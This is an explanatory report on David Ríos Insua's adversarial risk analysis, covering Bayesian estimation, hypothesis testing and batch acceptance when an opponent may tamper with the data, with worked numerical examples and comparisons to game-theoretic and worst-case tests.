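# David Ríos Insua on hypothesis testing and statistical decisions when an adversary alters the data

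## What changes in a statistical decision when someone tampers with the data?

David Ríos Insua is a Spanish statistician who studies decisions under uncertainty, especially those that an opponent is trying to spoil. He is a research professor at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (ICMAT) in Madrid, which also lists him as holder of its chair in adversarial risk analysis. Statisticians usually assume that data may be noisy but that no one has altered them to influence the decision. Ríos Insua and his colleagues study cases in which someone who benefits from an analyst's mistakes can alter the data before she sees them. ICMAT mentions applications including online fraud, spam, the screening of containers at ports, and naval radar signals that an enemy may jam.

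Ríos Insua wrote the two main papers with Jorge González-Ortega, his former doctoral student at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid; Fabrizio Ruggeri of Italy's National Research Council in Milan; and Refik Soyer of George Washington University. Rios Insua (2017), in a Delft talk titled *Expert judgement and adversarial problems*, listed point estimation, interval estimation, hypothesis testing, prediction, classification and machine learning as problems to rework with an adversary present, and ended the list with "All things adversarial???". A book chapter on point estimation (guessing one unknown number) followed in 2018. *Hypothesis Testing in Presence of Adversaries* (González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2021) then covered the choice between competing hypotheses; ICMAT's *Hypothesis testing in presence of adversaries* (2019) dates the online version to July 2019. A companion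 paper, *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Batch Acceptance Problems* (2021), covers the decision to accept or reject a whole batch of items.

### The decision without an attacker

All of this work extends statistical decision theory, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work of 1950. An analyst wants to know some state of the world, θ, that she cannot observe. She does observe data x, and the distribution of x depends on θ. In the Bayesian version of the theory she starts with a prior π(θ), which holds her beliefs before seeing any data, and a model π(x|θ), the probability of each possible data set if the state is θ. Bayes' theorem combines them into a posterior:

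π(θ|x) ∝ π(θ) π(x|θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the analyst rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to one.

Ruggeri's lecture slides *Adversarial Risk Analysis* illustrate Bayesian updating with a medical test. The test detects 95% of people with a disease and gives a false alarm for 10% of people without it. The physician's prior probability that the patient is ill is 1%. Ill patients who test positive make up 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 of all cases, and healthy patients who test positive make up 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099. The probability of illness after a positive result is therefore 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.099), or just under 9%.

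A posterior is not yet a decision. For that the analyst also needs a loss function, which gives the cost of taking decision d when the state is θ. The Bayes decision is the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. If d is an estimate of θ and the loss is the squared error (θ − d)², the expected loss works out as E[θ²|x] − 2d E[θ|x] + d². This is a parabola in d, and its lowest point is at d = E[θ|x], so the Bayes decision is the posterior mean. (With absolute instead of squared error it would be the posterior median.)

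### Putting an attacker between the data and the analyst

Now let a second agent get at the data. The analyst becomes the defender ("she" in the papers) and the second agent the attacker ("he"). Nature still produces x from θ. The attacker picks an action a, which turns x into y, and the defender sees only y. She would like to condition on x but cannot, so she has to average over every x that might lie behind y and over every action that might have led from one to the other:

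π(θ|y) ∝ π(θ) ∬ π(y|x,a) π(x|θ) π(a) dx da

The prior π(θ) and the data model π(x|θ) are the same as before. The factor π(y|x,a) describes what each of the attacker's actions does to the data. If the action is "add two to every reading", it puts all its probability on y = x + 2, and if the action is "leave the data alone", it puts all its probability on y = x. The last factor, π(a), is the attack forecast, which gives the defender's probability for each action the attacker might take. The defender keeps the same loss function and still minimises expected loss. Ríos Insua and his coauthors call this adversarial statistical decision theory. When the defender is certain that nobody has touched the data, the double integral disappears and Bayes' theorem takes its usual form.

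The formula assumes that the attacker chooses an action before seeing the data, because π(a) does not depend on x. If he can see the data first, the defender has to forecast π(a|x), a separate distribution over actions for each data set the attacker might see, which is much harder.

González-Ortega and colleagues distinguish adversaries who perturb the data from adversaries who modify the parameters of the process that generates them. In a data attack, the adversary (a "data-fiddler attacker" in the batch paper) changes existing data x. In a process attack, there is no clean x to recover because the adversary has changed the conditions under which the data arise. The defender therefore replaces π(x|θ) with a model π(y|θ,a) that already includes the attack a, and averages over a alone. For a single reading, the two attacks can coincide, since adding 2 to a measurement has the same effect as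 shifting the instrument's mean by 2. They differ in larger samples, where a data attacker can alter only three readings out of a hundred, while a process attacker changes the distribution that generates all of them.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, argue for modelling the attack even though statisticians already have robust methods for data that do not fit their assumptions. They regard tampering as a severe case of a wrong model, but one with a known structure. Robust methods typically loosen the data model to allow for errors of any kind. An attacker has an aim and limited means, and a defender who ignores this discards information. The argument is sound, provided the defender knows something about the aim and the means.

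### A worked estimate

A small example, invented for this report, shows the size of the correction. The unknown θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reading x is normal with mean θ and variance 1. The attacker adds 2 to the reading with probability 1/2 and otherwise does nothing. The loss is squared error, and the defender sees y = 3.

A defender who assumes that nobody altered the reading sets x = 3. The prior and the data have equal variance, so her estimate is the posterior mean of 1.5, halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the reading of 3.

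A defender who allows for the attack must consider two possibilities. Either nobody altered the reading, so x = 3 and the right estimate is 1.5, or the attacker added 2, so x = 1 and the right estimate is 0.5. Before any tampering, x has mean 0 and variance 2 (one unit from the prior, one from the noise), so its density is proportional to exp(−x²/4). This is exp(−9/4) ≈ 0.105 for a true reading of 3 and exp(−1/4) ≈ 0.779 for a true reading of 1. The two actions were equally likely beforehand, so the weights are 0.105/0.884 ≈ 0.12 for "untouched" and 0.779/0.884 ≈ 0.88 for "altered". The corrected estimate is 0.12 × 1.5 + 0.88 × 0.5 ≈ 0.62.

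The defender initially thought an attack as likely as not, but became 88% sure of one after seeing a 3, because that would be a surprising value for an unaltered reading. Averaged over all the readings she might see, the estimate that takes the reading at face value has an expected squared error of 1.00, while the corrected estimate has one of about 0.66. If the attacker never acts, the corrected estimate's error is still about 0.66, and the defender would do better to trust the reading, which would give an error of 0.50.

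How much she should correct depends heavily on the forecast she starts from. For the same reading, y = 3:

| Forecast probability of an attack | Probability after seeing y = 3 | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Other researchers have also put a prior probability on tampering. *Secure Estimation under Causative Attacks* (2018) considers data with m coordinates, of which an adversary can compromise at most K. It assigns one prior probability to the attack-free case and one to each possible set of compromised coordinates. With five coordinates and at most two compromised, there are fifteen attack scenarios. Ríos Insua and his colleagues add a method for arriving at such probabilities.

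### Where the attack forecast comes from

The method is adversarial risk analysis (ARA), which predates the statistical papers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 in the United States and 11 March 2004 in Madrid led to large security spending, some of which drew criticism, and standard risk analysis did not account for an opponent's intentions. David Banks, Jesús Ríos and Ríos Insua developed ARA during a research programme in Durham, North Carolina, and published it in 2009. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) describes ARA as a way to put into practice the Bayesian approach to games that Kadane and Larkey, and also Raiffa, had proposed in 1982.

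Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) advises only one side. González-Ortega's thesis, *Contribuciones al análisis de riesgos adversarios* (2019), describes this as maximising the decision-maker's expected utility while treating her adversaries' decisions as random variables. To get a distribution for an adversary's decision, she models his decision problem as she imagines it, placing probability distributions on any goals or beliefs she does not know. She then works out what he would do for each possible combination of goals and beliefs.

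The attacker's choice depends on what he expects the defender to do, so she cannot forecast it as she would the weather. In the example above, suppose he wants the estimate of θ to be as high as possible. Adding 2 raises the face-value estimate by exactly 1, but raises the corrected estimate by only about 0.65 on average. If he tampers only when he expects to raise the estimate by more than 0.8, he will attack a defender who trusts her data but not one who corrects them. But if she expects no attack, she has no reason to correct the data, and once she stops correcting them, he has a reason to attack.

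Game theorists break this circle with an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. To compute one, the analyst usually has to assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's beliefs and losses, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that in counterterrorism or cybersecurity this assumption requires people to disclose what they work hardest to conceal. Ruggeri (2025), in *Some Ideas about Adversarial Risk Analysis in Official Statistics*, likewise argues that the defender knows her own beliefs and preferences but can only guess at the attacker's.

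Game theory has dealt with private information since the 1960s, when John Harsanyi gave each player a "type" that only that player knows and defined an equilibrium over types. Banks and colleagues object that this approach still depends on a shared assumption, because the players must have a common prior over the types. They add that real people often do not play equilibrium strategies, that a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that solutions can be sensitive to the analyst's guesses about the opponent. They concede that none of these criticisms is decisive. In his Delft talk, Ríos Insua proposed starting with the game-theoretic solution, keeping it if it is robust to changes in the inputs, and turning to adversarial risk analysis (ARA) only if it is not.

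Without common knowledge, the defender's decision depends on π(a), which Banks and colleagues call the most difficult quantity to obtain in practice. The rest of the formula is ordinary statistical modelling. In *Adversarial risk analysis as a decomposition method for structured expert judgement modelling*, Ríos Insúa, Banks and colleagues (2021) defend the approach as a way to break a hard question into easier ones. An expert who cannot say how likely an attack is may still have useful views on the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs, and a model of his reasoning turns those views into a forecast. That seems a fair case for ARA over a bare guess. The defender must still decide how many levels of mutual guessing to model. Ríos Insúa and colleagues take a pragmatic view, suggesting that she go as deep as her information allows and put a non-informative distribution on whatever lies beyond.

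### Doubt about how the attacker reasons

A model of the attacker's reasoning can be wrong. Risk analysts commonly separate aleatory uncertainty, which is chance in the outcome once everyone has acted, from epistemic uncertainty, which here means not knowing the opponent's preferences and beliefs. Writers on ARA add concept uncertainty, which is doubt about how the opponent decides. Ruggeri's slides illustrate the three with a football manager preparing for a match. He does not know whether the opposing manager plans carefully or picks players at random (concept), or whether that manager would settle for a draw (epistemic). Even if he knew both line-ups, he could not know the score in advance (aleatory).

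Researchers model the attacker in several ways. A non-strategic attacker follows habit or chance, and the defender can forecast his actions from past data. An equilibrium-seeking attacker looks for an equilibrium of the game as he sees it. A level-k attacker reasons a fixed number of steps ahead. At level 1 he assumes his opponent is non-strategic, at level 2 he assumes his opponent is at level 1, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

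One level-2 example in the overview is a sealed-bid auction for a rare book between Daphne, who is being advised, and Apollo. Daphne assumes that Apollo treats her as non-strategic and thinks his chance of winning grows with the ninth power of his bid. His best bid is then 90% of the book's value to him. She does not know that value, but she gives it a triangular distribution from $140 to $200 with its peak at $170, so she expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely near $153. If the book is worth $175 to her, she can weigh her profit against her chance of winning. The overview gives her best bid as $161.67, which looks like a slip because expected profit peaks at about $156 with these distributions.

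When the defender cannot decide which type of attacker she faces, she can reconcile the various concepts "through a mixture", as the Delft talk suggested. She gives each type a probability, forecasts each type's behavior, and averages the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. In the example of the altered reading, suppose she gives 60% to a careless attacker who adds 2 half the time and 40% to a calculating one who adds 2 nine times in ten. Her overall forecast of an attack is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, and her estimate after seeing y = 3 falls from 0.62 to about 0.57. The reading also raises the probability that the attacker is the calculating type from 40% to about 52%, but no amount of data can raise the probability of a type she left off the list.

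## How does a hypothesis test take the attacker into account?

A hypothesis test chooses between competing descriptions of how the data arose. González-Ortega and colleagues concentrate on tests between two simple hypotheses, θ₀ and θ₁, where "simple" means that each hypothesis completely specifies the distribution of the data. They illustrate this with spam monitoring, where the defender judges a flow of messages that a spammer may have altered.

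### The defender's rule

The defender's loss is 0 when she chooses the correct hypothesis. Her two possible mistakes can have different losses, so she sets the loss from the worse one at 1 and the loss from the other at c, which is at most 1.

| Defender's decision | θ₀ is true | θ₁ is true |
|---|---|---|
| Support θ₀ | 0 | 1 |
| Support θ₁ | c | 0 |

After she sees y, supporting θ₀ has an expected loss of π(θ₁|y), and supporting θ₁ has an expected loss of c π(θ₀|y). She supports θ₀ when the first is no larger than the second. Write m₀(y) and m₁(y) for the probability density of y under each hypothesis, averaged over the attacks in her forecast and over the true data that might lie behind y. By Bayes' theorem, she supports θ₀ when

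m₁(y) / m₀(y) ≤ c π(θ₀) / π(θ₁)

This is the ordinary likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data. The attacker affects the test only through m₀ and m₁, and computing them requires the attack forecast.

### Simulating the attacker's choice

To forecast the attack, Ruggeri gives the attacker these losses in his lecture slides, with 0 ≤ c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ 1:

| Defender's decision | θ₀ is true | θ₁ is true |
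|---|---|---|
| Support θ₀ | 1 | 0 |
| Support θ₁ | c₁ | c₂ |

The attacker does best when the defender supports θ₀ and should not, and worst when she supports θ₀ correctly. The attack itself costs him nothing in this version. He also has to choose it before he sees x and without knowing which hypothesis is true, so he picks one action for all the data that might come through. The expected loss of action a is

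ψ(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(θᵢ) ∬ l(dⱼ, θᵢ) p(dⱼ|y) p(y|x,a) p(x|θᵢ) dy dx

where l is his loss, dⱼ is the defender's decision to support θⱼ, and every p is a belief of his. The defender puts a probability distribution on each of these and simulates:

1. Draw one complete set of beliefs and losses for the attacker.
2. Compute ψ(a) for every available attack and note which has the lowest value.
3. Repeat this K times.
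4. Use the share of the K draws in which an attack came out best as its forecast probability.

Each simulated attacker has definite preferences and chooses his attack accordingly. The forecast is spread over several attacks because the defender is unsure which of these attackers she faces. A large K reduces the sampling noise (with K = 100,000, the standard error on a share of 0.85 is about 0.001), but it can't correct a poor choice of distributions in step 1.

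### Where the guessing stops

To model most of the attacker's beliefs, the defender can start from her own prior and data model and add some uncertainty around them. The exception is p(dⱼ|y), his belief about what she will decide when she sees y. Her decision depends on what she expects him to do, so modeling this belief starts a regress of mutual guessing.

In Ruggeri's numerical example, a non-informative distribution ends the guessing almost immediately. The simulated attacker supposes that the defender assigns probabilities ε₀, ε₁ and ε₋₁ to the three possible attacks, drawn from a uniform distribution over all combinations that add up to one.

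The example simplifies further by having the simulated attacker assume that the defender supports each hypothesis with probability proportional to how well it predicts y. He ignores her prior and her losses. This is a convenient way to stop the regress, but the defender he imagines does not follow the rule derived above, which minimises expected loss and switches sharply from one decision to the other at a threshold. A reading close to zero would certainly lead the real defender to support θ₀ in the example below, but the simulated attacker still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she supports θ₁.

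### Readings that someone may have doubled or halved

In the example, the defender sees one reading from an exponential distribution with rate θ. Its density is θe^(−θx) and its mean is 1/θ, so a higher rate means smaller readings on average. She must choose between θ₀ = 2 and θ₁ = 1. The priors are equal and c = 3/4. The attacker can leave the reading unchanged, double it or halve it.

If nobody interferes, she supports rate 2 when e^(−y) ≤ (3/4) × 2e^(−2y), which means y ≤ ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Next, Ruggeri supposes that she knows the attacker's probabilities, which are 1/2 for keeping, 1/6 for doubling and 1/3 for halving. The threshold falls to 0.3723. Finally, he drops that assumption and estimates the probabilities by simulation. The attacker's prior for rate 1 is uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, c₁ is 0, and c₂ is uniform between 1/2 and 1. With 100,000 draws, the forecast is about 0.04 for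 keeping, 0.85 for doubling and 0.11 for halving, and the threshold rises to 0.7374. This makes sense because if the attacker has probably doubled the reading, the true one was probably shorter, so she should support rate 2 for longer observed readings than before.

The arithmetic follows from the formulas on the slides, but those formulas omit the factors 1/2 and 2 from the densities of doubled and halved readings. Doubling a reading spreads the same probability over twice the range, so the density has to fall by half. A doubled reading therefore has density (θ/2)e^(−θy/2), and a halved one has density 2θe^(−2θy). Omitting the factors gives doubling twice its proper weight and gives halving only half its proper weight. The thresholds were recalculated for this report with the factors restored. They are about 0.297 instead of 0.3723 for the known probabilities, and about 0.574 instead of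 0.7374 for the simulated forecast, assuming that forecast is unchanged.

There is also reason to doubt the forecast, because the simulated attacker believes that the data follow a gamma distribution with mean θ, whereas exponential data with rate θ have mean 1/θ. He therefore expects longer readings under rate 2 than under rate 1, when they are really shorter. For a typical simulated attacker with equal priors, c₂ = 3/4 and equal ε's, and with exponential data, mean readings of 2 and 1, as on the slides, give an expected loss of about 0.37 for doubling, 0.39 for keeping and 0.41 for halving. With the correct means of 1/2 and 1, all three losses are between 0.46 and 0.48, and halving has the lowest by a small margin. The 0.85 therefore illustrates how the method works, but it is probably not what the method would give for the problem as stated.

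Even a defender who trusted the forecast would gain little from it here. The table, again calculated for this report, shows her expected loss at four thresholds. If she supported rate 1 without looking at the data, her expected loss would be 0.375.

| Threshold | Reading kept | Reading doubled | Reading halved | Average under the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.352 | 0.3338 | 0.3444 | 0.3444 | 0.3440 |
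| 0.405 (ignores the attacker) | 0.3333 | 0.3418 | 0.3519 | 0.3425 |
| 0.574 (corrected) | 0.3373 | 0.3360 | 0.3791 | 0.3408 |
| 0.737 (slides) | 0.3466 | 0.3336 | 0.4052 | 0.3420 |

Moving from 0.405 to the best threshold saves only 0.0017, because one exponential reading gives very little information about its rate, with or without an attacker. The prior matters more. Ruggeri points out that with priors of 1/3 for rate 2 and 2/3 for rate 1, the defender should support rate 1 whatever she sees. This holds for any attack forecast once the prior for rate 2 is below 0.4, because no reading can favour rate 2 by more than two to one.

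### What changes with many readings

The attack matters far more when the defender has a long series of readings and the attacker has to treat them all alike. The defender can then estimate the rate of the altered data almost exactly, but doubled rate-2 data have the same distribution as untouched rate-1 data.

| Rate of the data she sees | If the true rate is 2 | If the true rate is 1 |
|---|---|---|
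| 4 | He halved them | Impossible |
| 2 | He kept them | He halved them |
| 1 | He doubled them | He kept them |
| 1/2 | Impossible | He doubled them |

The defender can tell the true rate if she observes a rate of 4 or 1/2, but if she observes 2 or 1 she has to rely on her forecast, because more data will not help. Under the forecast of 0.04, 0.85 and 0.11, she should take an observed rate of 1 as a sign that the true rate is 2, and an observed rate of 2 as a sign that it is 1. If the forecast is right, her expected loss is 0.035. If she took the data at face value, it would be about 0.374, almost as much as if she had ignored them.

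But if the forecast is wrong and nobody altered the data, the defender who corrects for an attack is wrong every time, with an expected loss of 0.875, while the one who trusts the data is always right. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a poor prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but here more data don't help, because the data look the same under an attack as under the other hypothesis.

### Tests built on an equilibrium

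Most earlier work on the problem used game theory, and according to ICMAT the 2021 article includes a game-theoretic version of its own test for comparison. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, study the somewhat different question of whether an attacker is present at all. A normal user produces n independent observations from a known distribution p. An attacker picks a distribution q from a known set Q, at a cost c(q), and produces his observations from q. He wants to escape detection while keeping c(q) low, and the defender wants to minimise a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms. The game assumes that each side knows the other's aims and costs, and Ríos Insua and his colleagues want to avoid this assumption of common knowledge.

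Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that an equilibrium exists if the players may randomise, and that the defender can play it with a likelihood ratio test. They have no general way to compute the attacker's equilibrium strategy, so they can't generally compute the exact test either. They do obtain the error exponent, the number E for which the probability of error shrinks roughly like e^(−En) as the number of observations n grows. Under their assumptions, this exponent is the same as if the attacker always used q*, his cheapest option, because with enough data the defender will catch almost anything he tries and he gains little by spending more.

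One of those assumptions is that every distribution in Q is far enough from p, compared with q*. They show what happens without it in an example with binary data, where p gives a 1 half the time and q* gives a 1 nine times in ten, but the attacker can accept a penalty to lower that to as little as six in ten. The formula predicts an exponent of about 0.111, but the computed equilibrium has one of about 0.032, because the attacker finds it worthwhile to accept the penalty for data that look more normal. Over 100 observations, these exponents give roughly e^(−11.1), or 0.000015, and e^(−3.2), or 0.04.

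Other researchers have extended these games to defenders who can decide when to stop collecting data. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) notes that several earlier models let the adversary act under only one of the two hypotheses. It argues that a model can also reasonably let him act under all of them, as the exponential example does.

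An equilibrium shows how each side should respond once it has fully accounted for the other's reasoning, which the simulation follows only part of the way. This is valuable if the attacker can study the defender's test, for instance because she uses it every day. It is less useful if she has misjudged his costs, because the calculation doesn't allow for uncertainty about them.

### Tests that assume the worst

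A defender can also consider only what the attacker is able to do, without assuming anything about his aims. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) gives each hypothesis a set of possible distributions. Before each observation, the adversary looks at all the earlier ones and picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The defender knows the sets, which must not overlap, and can stop whenever she has enough evidence.

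Her test finds the pairs of distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart, and uses them to keep running scores of the evidence. Whatever the adversary picks, the score for the true hypothesis rises on average by at least a fixed amount per observation.

Suppose, for example, that an adversary can change a coin's chance of heads before each toss, but only between 0.2 and 0.4 under one hypothesis and between 0.6 and 0.8 under the other. The hypotheses are hardest to tell apart when the chances are 0.4 and 0.6. If the defender stops as soon as heads or tails leads by 12, the probability that she is wrong is at most 1/(1 + 1.5¹²), or about 0.8%. She needs about 60 tosses on average in the worst case, and about 20 if the adversary keeps the chance of heads at 0.2. Modak and colleagues prove that letting the defender choose when to stop gives a strictly better trade-off between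 the two kinds of error than fixing the number of observations in advance.

In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) obtain a similar guarantee for a defender who can't store her data. Her test is a machine that moves among S internal states as observations arrive. The adversary knows which hypothesis is true and sees every past observation and state. Managoli and Prabhakaran construct a machine with S + 1 states whose long-run error is no worse than the best any S-state machine could achieve. For the coin above, their result is exact, and 13 states are enough to bring the long-run error as close as the defender likes to the same 0.8%.

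These guarantees hold against any adversary who stays within the sets, whatever his skill or goals, but the sets must be correct and must not overlap. In the exponential example they overlap. An adversary who knows the true rate can double the data when the rate is 2 and leave them unchanged when it is 1, so the defender sees the same distribution either way. Her best guarantee is 0.375, which she gets by ignoring the data and always supporting rate 1.

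Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, let the defender decline to decide, but only if an adversary is present. That would not help her here either, because the ambiguous rates of 1 and 2 are exactly the ones that unaltered data produce.

### How far to trust the forecast

The obvious objection to the test of González-Ortega and colleagues is that a wrong forecast of the attack can leave the defender worse off than if she had ignored the attacker. The calculations above support this objection. With one reading, using a threshold of 0.574 instead of 0.405 lowers her expected loss by about 0.006 if the attacker doubles the reading, but raises it by about 0.027 if he halves it. With many readings, a wrong forecast can turn a perfect test into one that always fails.

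The reply is that a worst-case rule ignores what she knows about the attacker. If she has good reason to think that the attacker usually doubles the data, it makes no sense to plan for an omniscient opponent and disregard the readings. Her forecast doesn't have to be precise either. When she sees a long series with rate 1, her decision depends only on whether doubling is at least 4/3 times as likely as leaving the data unchanged. Forecasting 0.6 for doubling and 0.3 for no change leads to the same decision as forecasting 0.85 and 0.04.

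Which of these arguments is stronger depends on the problem. For the coin, the worst-case test is hard to improve on because it needs only a few dozen tosses and no opinion about the adversary. For the long exponential series, that test is useless, and the defender has to rely on a forecast or ignore the data. For a single reading, a threshold of 0.352 is a reasonable compromise. With it, an attacker who doesn't know the true rate can't push her expected loss above 0.3444, and no other single threshold gives a better guarantee. Compared with the threshold that is best under the forecast, it raises her expected loss by 0.003 if the forecast is right and lowers it by 0.035 if the attacker halves the reading instead.

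## When should a batch be accepted if someone may have tampered with it?

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Batch Acceptance Problems* gives a rule for a defender who must accept or reject a whole batch of items, such as shipping containers, e-mails or packages of fresh food. She can observe only how many items the batch holds, and she knows that an opponent may have put faulty items into it. The paper builds on an application in the article by González-Ortega and colleagues, where the two hypotheses are "every item is acceptable" and "at least one item is faulty".

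### Batches that nobody has touched

Let θ now be the probability that an item is acceptable. If the items are independent, all m items in a batch are acceptable with probability θ^m. The defender doesn't know θ, so she gives it a Beta distribution, which is convenient for unknown proportions because new data only change its two parameters. If she starts from Beta(α, β) and then receives r items, s of them acceptable, her posterior is Beta(α + s, β + r − s).

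Accepting a batch with a fault in it costs her 1, and rejecting a fault-free batch costs her c. Her expected loss is 1 − E[θ^m] if she accepts and c E[θ^m] if she rejects, so she accepts when

E[θ^m] ≥ 1/(1 + c)

The left-hand side falls as m grows, so the rule amounts to a maximum batch size.

In an example invented for this report, the defender starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and receives 98 acceptable items in a row, so her posterior is Beta(99, 1). E[θ^m] is then 99/(99 + m). With c = 1 this has to be at least 1/2, so she accepts batches of up to 99 items. If the next item were faulty, her posterior would become Beta(99, 2) and the limit would drop to 41.

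Her uncertainty about θ makes her more willing to accept. If she knew that θ was 0.99, the mean of Beta(99, 1), her limit would be 68. For large batches, the possibility that θ is above 0.99 raises E[θ^m] more than the possibility that it is below 0.99 lowers it.

This loss function suits a port looking for smuggled weapons, where one may be as bad as ten. For electronic components it makes more sense to count the faults. If each accepted fault costs c′, the defender accepts when

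m c′ (1 − E[θ]) ≤ c E[θ^m]

With c′ = 1, the limit in the example falls from 99 to 61. If each fault costs only 0.1, it rises to 269.

Oddly, both versions assign no loss to rejecting a batch that contains even one faulty item, however many good items go back with it. A port that turned away 200 sound containers because of one bad one would almost certainly count that as a loss.

### Why a large batch is suspicious

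An attacker can inject new faulty items, convert some of the existing items into faulty ones, or do both. Injecting y items into a batch of m raises the defender's count to n = m + y, but conversion doesn't change the count.

To use that trace, the defender needs to know what size to expect. The model gives the number of arriving items a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual choice for independent arrivals at a steady rate. Without an attacker she could forget about λ once she had counted the items. With an attacker who injects items, the batch is clean only if he added nothing and all n original items are acceptable:

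P(clean | n) = E[θⁿ] × p(m = n) p(y = 0 | m = n) / Σ p(m) p(y = n − m | m)

The sum over every original size m from 0 to n covers every way she could end up with n items, so the fraction is the probability that he added nothing, given the size she sees. She accepts the batch when P(clean | n) is at least 1/(1 + c).

Suppose 20 items arrive on average, and she expects the attacker to add five faulty items with probability 0.2 and otherwise do nothing.

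| Batch size she sees | Probability that he added items | Probability that all are acceptable if he did not | Probability that the batch is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 26 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

Her limit falls from 99 to 25. Part of the drop comes from the mere possibility of an attack. If she multiplied 99/(99 + n) by 0.8 and ignored the size as evidence of tampering, the limit would be 59. The rest comes from using that evidence, since her probability of tampering rises with the size of the batch. It stays at 20% for a batch of 22, which is about as likely with the five extra items as without them.

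If the attacker converted items instead, again with probability 0.2, the count would give her no clue and 59 would be the right limit.

The limit of 25 also depends on the normal traffic and how well she knows it. If 40 items arrived on average, the limit would be 45. If she were unsure about the rate and gave it a gamma distribution with mean 20 and variance 20, the limit would be 28, because a large batch could then be due to a busy period.

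If her forecast is right, lowering the limit from 99 to 25 reduces her expected loss from about 0.33 to 0.30. If nobody is tampering, it raises the loss from about 0.17 to 0.23, since she now rejects 11% of batches just for being large. That is a fairly large increase to risk for a modest reduction, so she should have some real grounds for her 20% figure before lowering the limit.

### How many items would he add?

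The example takes the forecast as given. In the full method the defender obtains it by simulating the attacker's problem, as she does for the hypothesis test. He gains g for each of his own faulty items that she accepts, and h for each accepted item that was faulty anyway. Each item he adds costs him f, whether or not she accepts the batch. (Converting an item has its own cost, e.) If he believes that she accepts a batch of n items with probability p(n), his expected gain from adding y items to a batch of m is

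y (g p(m + y) − f) + h p(m + y) m (1 − E[θ])

Each extra item benefits him if she accepts the batch, but may make her less likely to accept it. If she rejects the batch, he also loses whatever he would have gained from the faults already in it.

Suppose the attacker thinks the defender's limit is equally likely to be any number from 21 to 40, g and h are both 1, and 1% of the original items are faulty. If each added item costs him 1/2, he does best to add five to a batch of 20. If each costs 1/4, he adds eight, and if each costs more than 1, he adds none. He adds more to smaller batches, such as nine items to a batch of 12 when each costs 1/2. The defender doesn't know g, h or f, so she draws them from uniform distributions in her simulation.

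As in the hypothesis test, the difficult part is his guess about her rule, here p(n). A simple way to stop the regress is to draw the probability he assigns to acceptance from a uniform distribution as well. But if the same draw applies to every batch size, each added item brings him the same expected gain, g p − f, and he would add items without end whenever this is positive. The defender therefore has to cap the number he can add or assume that he expects her to reject larger batches more often.

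The rule is also vulnerable to an attacker who learns the limit. If he knew it was 25 and gained on balance from each item he added, he would top up every smaller batch to 25. Her forecast that he adds five items with probability 0.2 would then be badly wrong. He might not need to know the limit, because when one fault is as bad for her as many, adding one item does as much damage as adding five and is harder to notice. With a limit of 25, she accepts 56% of the batches to which he adds five items and 84% of those to which he adds one. If she expected him to add one item instead of five, still with probability 0.2, her best limit would be 36. She would then reject fewer batches, but only because a batch's size would be weaker evidence of tampering.

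*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Batch Acceptance Problems* develops optimal policies against injection and conversion combined, and illustrates the method with review spam, or fake product reviews. A website usually has more information than the number of reviews it receives. The paper cites detectors that use the wording of reviews, the rating habits of reviewers and patterns over time. A size limit makes more sense as a quick first screen for deciding which batches to examine more closely.

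### When the seller chooses how much evidence to show

A seller can influence a buyer's decision without falsifying anything, by choosing how much evidence to provide. Lindley and Singpurwalla (1991), in *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, studied a manufacturer and a consumer who disagree about the quality of a product. The manufacturer offers to test some items in the hope that the results will change the consumer's mind. Their advice is for the manufacturer, who supplies the data and has to decide how many items to test.

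Let δ be the share of defective items. The consumer has a Beta(α₁, α₂) prior on δ, and his utility from accepting the batch falls linearly with δ. After seeing d defective items in a sample of n, he accepts if his posterior mean for δ, (α₁ + d)/(α₁ + α₂ + n), is at most a cutoff that depends on his utilities. The manufacturer pays for each item in the sample. She prefers him to accept unless the batch is so poor that selling it would damage her reputation.

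If she knows his prior and his cutoff, she can plan the sample precisely. Suppose, in another example invented for this report, that his prior is Beta(2, 8), his cutoff is 0.15, and she is sure that 5% of her items are defective. A sample of three or fewer can't persuade him, even with no defects. With four items, he accepts if none is defective, which happens 81% of the time. With five to nine items, he still allows no defects, so each extra item lowers her chance of a sale, down to 63% at nine. With ten items, he allows one defect, and her chance rises to 91%.

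Lindley and Singpurwalla assumed that the manufacturer knows the consumer's beliefs and preferences. In *Adversarial Life Testing* (1993), they made a similar assumption about tests of how long products last. The two sides start from different priors, but the manufacturer knows the consumer's criteria for accepting or rejecting.

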